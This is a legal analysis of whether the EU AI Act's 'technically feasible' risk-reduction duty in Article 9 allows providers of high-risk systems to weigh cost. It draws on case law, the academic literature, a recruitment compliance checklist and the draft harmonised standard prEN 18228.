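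The offshore directive shows that EU safety law can take cost into account, but it does not show that the AI Act does. Its definition of "acceptable" applies only to that directive, and it suggests that EU lawmakers write out the gross disproportion test when they want it. Even if a court borrowed the definition for the AI Act, it would fit the test for residual risk, where the word "acceptable" appears, and would not change the "technically feasible" requirement in the design step.

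The European Court of Justice considered the British test in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), case C-127/05. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and the Commission argued that the "reasonably practicable" clause in Britain's 1974 Act unlawfully weakened this duty. It cited a recital that worker safety should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations". Britain replied that the exception was narrow, because employers had to prove gross disproportion and courts ignored their financial position.

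The Commission lost. The court held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. It also found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the safety duty required. The Commission had accepted that employers need not eliminate all risk, and that some risks are too small to need precautions. The court therefore decided only that the Commission had failed to prove its case. It did not rule that a gross disproportion test satisfies EU law, and the case concerned employers rather than products.

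The court was also cautious about drafting history. Britain and Ireland had asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause in the directive, and the other negotiators had refused. The Commission took this as proof that employers were liable without fault. The court disagreed, because the two countries had wanted the clause to solve a particular problem in how common-law courts read absolute duties. The same caution applies to the words that negotiators removed from the AI Act.

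Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi, who advised the court before it decided, had gone further. He also recommended dismissing the case, but he sided against Britain on cost. According to McDonald, he wrote that the test under the directive was whether it is "technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk", and that EU law did not permit employers to weigh this against cost. Article 9(5)(a) of the AI Act, which became law 17 years later, uses almost the same words.

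Mengozzi's opinion supports a strict reading of Article 9, because he used "technically feasible" specifically to exclude cost. But the opinion was not binding, and the court neither adopted nor rejected that part of it. McDonald thought the court would normally accept the argument if the Commission brought a new case on that basis. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, thought the judgment left the meaning of many other safety rules open. The phrase "technically feasible" was Mengozzi's own summary of the duty and does not appear in the 1989 directive, and there is no evidence that the drafters of the AI Act took it from him.

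## What the wording demands: the competing readings

The design clause in Article 9(5)(a) of the AI Act has two competing readings. On the strict reading, a provider must keep reducing a risk through design until no available technique would reduce it further, whatever the cost. On the proportionality reading, the rest of Article 9 and the general principles of EU law let the provider stop when a further measure would cost too much for what it achieves. Courts have not had to choose between them, because the high-risk rules do not start to apply until December 2027.

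### The strict reading

The best argument for the strict reading is the wording itself. "Feasible" on its own might cover money as well as engineering, since people often call a plan unfeasible when they cannot afford it. "Technically" removes most of that ambiguity. A company that could retrain its CV-screening tool but does not want to pay for it faces a financial obstacle rather than a technical one. This argument relies on the English text, but all official language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so a court would also check the others.

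Article 50(2) of the Act uses the same phrase and adds cost. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial, using methods that work well "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account "the costs of implementation" among other things. If technical feasibility already included cost, the drafters would have had little reason to mention cost separately. Article 9 has no such addition, and the negotiators dropped Parliament's proposals to weigh benefits and to judge risks "reasonably".

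Under the strict reading, a provider may stop short of zero risk when the remaining techniques are still experimental, or when a change would create as much risk as it removes. But it cannot stop just because the next improvement is small and expensive. It would have to spend €30 million rebuilding the CV tool, for example, even if the rebuild only cut wrongful rejections from 100 to 99 in every 10,000 qualified applicants.

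### The case for a cost limit

Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticise duties of this kind in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict, and a provider can always add one more test, filter or safeguard, so it cannot know when it has done enough.

They also expect companies to weigh costs anyway and hide it. After the Commission ruled out economic considerations for medical devices, some consultants advised manufacturers to record the economic impact of risks in a separate document, so an inspector who reads the official risk file cannot see why the company stopped reducing a risk.

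In practice, companies under such a duty stop reducing risk once they reach the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this test circular because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. If the term means good industry practice, the leading companies influence how much safety the law requires. Their example is Google, which in early 2023 decided to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept so that OpenAI would not outcompete it.

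Cost can matter to the public too. Providers pass some of their costs on to customers, and a very expensive safety duty could keep a useful system, such as one that reduces bias in lending, off the market.

These criticisms addressed the Commission's 2021 draft. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's version, which included the words "technically feasible", partly because the Commission had no record of interpreting that phrase literally. But they thought the phrase would be workable only if courts read it together with Parliament's other amendments on reasonableness, and they suggested ALARP as an alternative that would not depend on those amendments. The final Act dropped the two amendments that would have done most to make the phrase workable. Their paper is a good argument for a cost limit, but it does not show that Article 9 contains one.

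The main objection to a cost limit is that it would let the provider decide what other people's rights are worth, often before any authority has looked at the system. The provider pays for a safety measure, while applicants, patients or borrowers suffer the harm if the provider leaves it out. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that providers have a commercial interest in resolving uncertainty in favour of lower costs. They propose giving safety more weight than cost and involving regulators and the people affected, but Article 9 requires neither.

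### The proportionality reading

Supporters of the proportionality reading can start from Article 9(3), which limits the article to risks that design or information may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. A provider that could reduce a risk only at absurd expense could argue that the risk falls outside Article 9.

But "reasonably" determines which risks the article covers, not how far a provider must reduce each one. In the earlier triage example, retraining the software for €1 million is a reasonable way to mitigate the risk of missed emergencies. Article 9 therefore covers that risk, and the design clause also applies to the €30 million rebuild. This is strange, because the rebuild might be unreasonable if it were the only option, but it becomes compulsory once a cheap measure exists. A court could avoid this result by applying "reasonably" to each measure.

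A broad reading of Article 9(3) also has an odd result, because it would exempt the risks that are most expensive to fix from both the design clause and the requirement that residual risk be acceptable.

Article 9(4) calls for "an appropriate balance" between the high-risk requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy under Article 15. This gives the triage company a good argument against lowering the threshold until the software flags nearly everyone, because that would sharply reduce the accuracy that the Act also requires. Article 9(4) therefore makes the literal reading less strict where a safety measure makes a system less useful, but it does not help a company that objects only to the measure's cost.

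Under Recital 64, which is more direct, the measures providers take to comply should be "proportionate and effective to meet the objectives" of the Act. Teichmann argues from this recital, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, that an appropriate measure must both work and be worth its burden. But a recital cannot override an article, and "proportionate" could also mean that measures must be strong enough for the risk.

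Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, which requires EU rules to suit their aim, go no further than necessary and not impose excessive burdens. Courts prefer interpretations that respect this principle and the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. But courts cannot use the principle to override clear wording, and the Charter also protects the people at risk, for example against discrimination.

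The principle may matter more in enforcement. An authority that finds a breach must still choose a proportionate penalty, so a provider that refused the €30 million rebuild might receive a small fine. That would soften the effect of the strict reading without changing the duty.

Another argument is that the final Act relaxed the 2021 draft by dropping "as far as possible". On this view, "technically feasible" is only a reminder to providers to build safety into the design, and the only standard is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider could then stop reducing risk as soon as the next measure cost more than the harm it would prevent.

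The change of wording does not support this conclusion, which would leave the design clause with almost no effect. The Act still uses the older phrase in Article 15(4), which requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The argument would also make Article 9 weaker than ALARP, the standard the Commission rejected for medical devices. If the negotiators had wanted an even lower standard, they would probably have said so in the text.

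### The ALARP interpretation

Teichmann goes further and argues that the rules for high-risk systems put ALARP into practice, so that providers must reduce risk until doing more would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits". The Act's risk levels resemble the three ALARP bands, but they reflect lawmakers' decisions about which systems to regulate and do not determine when the provider of a high-risk system may stop reducing a risk.

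Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, although EU lawmakers wrote that test into the offshore safety directive. To support the claim, Teichmann cites a 2021 article about ALARP and investment risk, which is weak evidence about the AI Act. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible" as a synonym for ALARP, which contradicts the Commission's position on medical devices. Elsewhere in the same paper, Teichmann suggests that some bias may be tolerable if the provider "has done everything technically feasible", which is close to the strict reading. The ALARP interpretation is therefore better understood as a proposal for how authorities should apply Article 9 than as a description of its wording.

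### Discrimination and other rights

Both readings are harder to apply when the harm is discrimination or loss of privacy. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, examine how to measure such risks. The Commission's impact assessment for the Act concluded that it could not put a money value on the effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes put a value on such effects when they award damages. In Bindl v Commission, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But compensation for one person after the event is not necessarily a fair price for exposing others to the same harm. For rights such as freedom of expression, Gasiola and colleagues consider money an alien measure.

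One proposal is to rank harms by severity, for instance from low to very high, and then consider probability. Multiplying severity by probability can make a grave but unlikely harm look minor. If authorities adopted the proportionality reading, ranking by severity first would stop a provider from dismissing a serious violation of rights just because it is rare.

The result also depends on what the provider counts. Suppose a CV tool wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 10,000 because of a disability. The risk per application looks tiny, but across a million applications a year, the tool would wrongly reject about 100 people. A provider could also collect very little data, observe no discrimination and estimate the probability as zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such manipulation "risk hacking" and warn against letting providers choose the method.

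Their paper describes the Act as balancing risks against a system's purpose and the costs of regulation. This balancing mainly explains how lawmakers sorted AI systems into risk levels. It does not imply that each provider may do the same balancing for each safety measure, as the proportionality reading would allow.

Other laws limit what a provider can call "acceptable". If the remaining bias amounts to unlawful discrimination, the provider can hardly accept it under Article 9, however much it would cost to remove. A difference in rejection rates is not always unlawful, because EU equality law allows neutral practices that disadvantage a group if they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

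The meaning of "feasible" is also less clear for rights than for physical safety. A provider may need to know which applicants are disabled to check whether its tool disadvantages them, but collecting that information intrudes on their privacy. Reducing the risk of discrimination then increases the risk to privacy, and there may be no design that minimises both. Even on the strict reading, the provider has to weigh one right against the other, although it still cannot take its own costs into account.

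### A checklist for recruitment software

Companies may adopt the proportionality reading without noticing. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* presents 488 questions for providers of recruitment systems, which Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) developed from the high-risk requirements with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The checklist keeps the words "as far as technically feasible" when it restates the design duty, and includes a question about which alternatives the provider considered. For risks that remain, however, the provider is asked to explain why "elimination is not reasonably feasible".

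A provider that could remove a bias for €30 million might honestly write that elimination is not *reasonably* feasible, even though it is *technically* feasible. The checklist question also covers only elimination, whereas the Act requires providers to reduce the risks they cannot eliminate. Punzi and colleagues do not argue for a cost limit, so the change from "technically" to "reasonably" may be accidental. Their checklist has no legal force.

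The checklist is for systems built on another company's large language model. The maker of a recruitment tool often cannot inspect or retrain a closed model, so some design changes are possible only for the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues stress that the provider of the finished system remains responsible for compliance. If feasibility depended only on what that provider could change, a company could lighten its duty by buying a closed model. A stricter approach would treat the choice of model as a design decision and require the provider to consider whether a different model would reduce the risk.

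### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard could settle much of this in practice. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time". According to a note, this means generally accepted good practice, and not necessarily experimental research.

This definition could make cost indirectly relevant, because a method rarely becomes normal practice while few companies can afford it. The Commission interprets machinery law in a similar way. But Article 8(1) only requires providers to take the state of the art into account. A mature technique that most companies avoid because of its price is still technically feasible, so the definition does not settle the dispute.

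The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two makers of similar CV-screening tools could therefore set different limits for wrongful rejections and both follow the standard. The contents list includes a process for setting and updating the criteria, a hierarchy of risk controls, and annexes on objective evidence and on interference with fundamental rights. Another annex covers how the standard relates to the AI Act, as the Annexes Z did for medical devices.

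iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page records that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. National deadlines for comments differed. Greece's ended on 30 June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and Germany's on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The last steps could be quick. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the standards bodies may now publish key AI standards without the usual formal vote if the vote at the comment stage is positive. The forecast leaves about eight months for the Official Journal to list the standard before the first high-risk rules apply.

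The people who write the standard will influence how companies judge risks to other people's rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that standards committees consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply.

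The Commission could also clarify the duty in guidelines. Gasiola and colleagues found that neither the Commission's impact assessment nor its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices gave a method for calculating risk. Teichmann expected guidelines on high-risk uses in 2026, but guidance on which uses are high-risk would not necessarily explain how far providers must reduce a risk.

### What a provider would have to document

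The two readings require much of the same evidence. They differ mainly in the reasons a provider may give for rejecting a design change.

| In the risk file | Strict reading | Proportionality reading |
|---|---|---|
| Design options | Every mature technique that could reduce the risk, with test results | The same |
| Valid reasons for rejecting an option | It does not work, is still experimental, or conflicts with another requirement or right | The same, or its burden is out of proportion to the reduction in risk |
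| Cost | Not a valid reason | Estimated cost, expected reduction in harm, and the weight given to each |
| Remaining risk | The criteria for acceptable risk, and why the system meets them | The same |
| When to reconsider | When a new technique matures | Also when a known technique becomes cheaper |

A known retraining method would halve the wrongful rejections made by the CV tool described earlier. On the strict reading, the provider must retrain the tool or show that the method does not work on its system. On the proportionality reading, the provider could also refuse because of cost, but it would need strong figures to justify leaving twice as many people wrongly rejected.

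A file that satisfies the strict reading should also satisfy the proportionality reading, but the reverse is not true. If an authority later adopts the strict reading, a cost calculation in the file proves that the provider knowingly omitted a feasible measure, and the money saved by omitting it could increase the fine. Providers therefore have a reason to leave such calculations out of the file, the concealment that Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned about.
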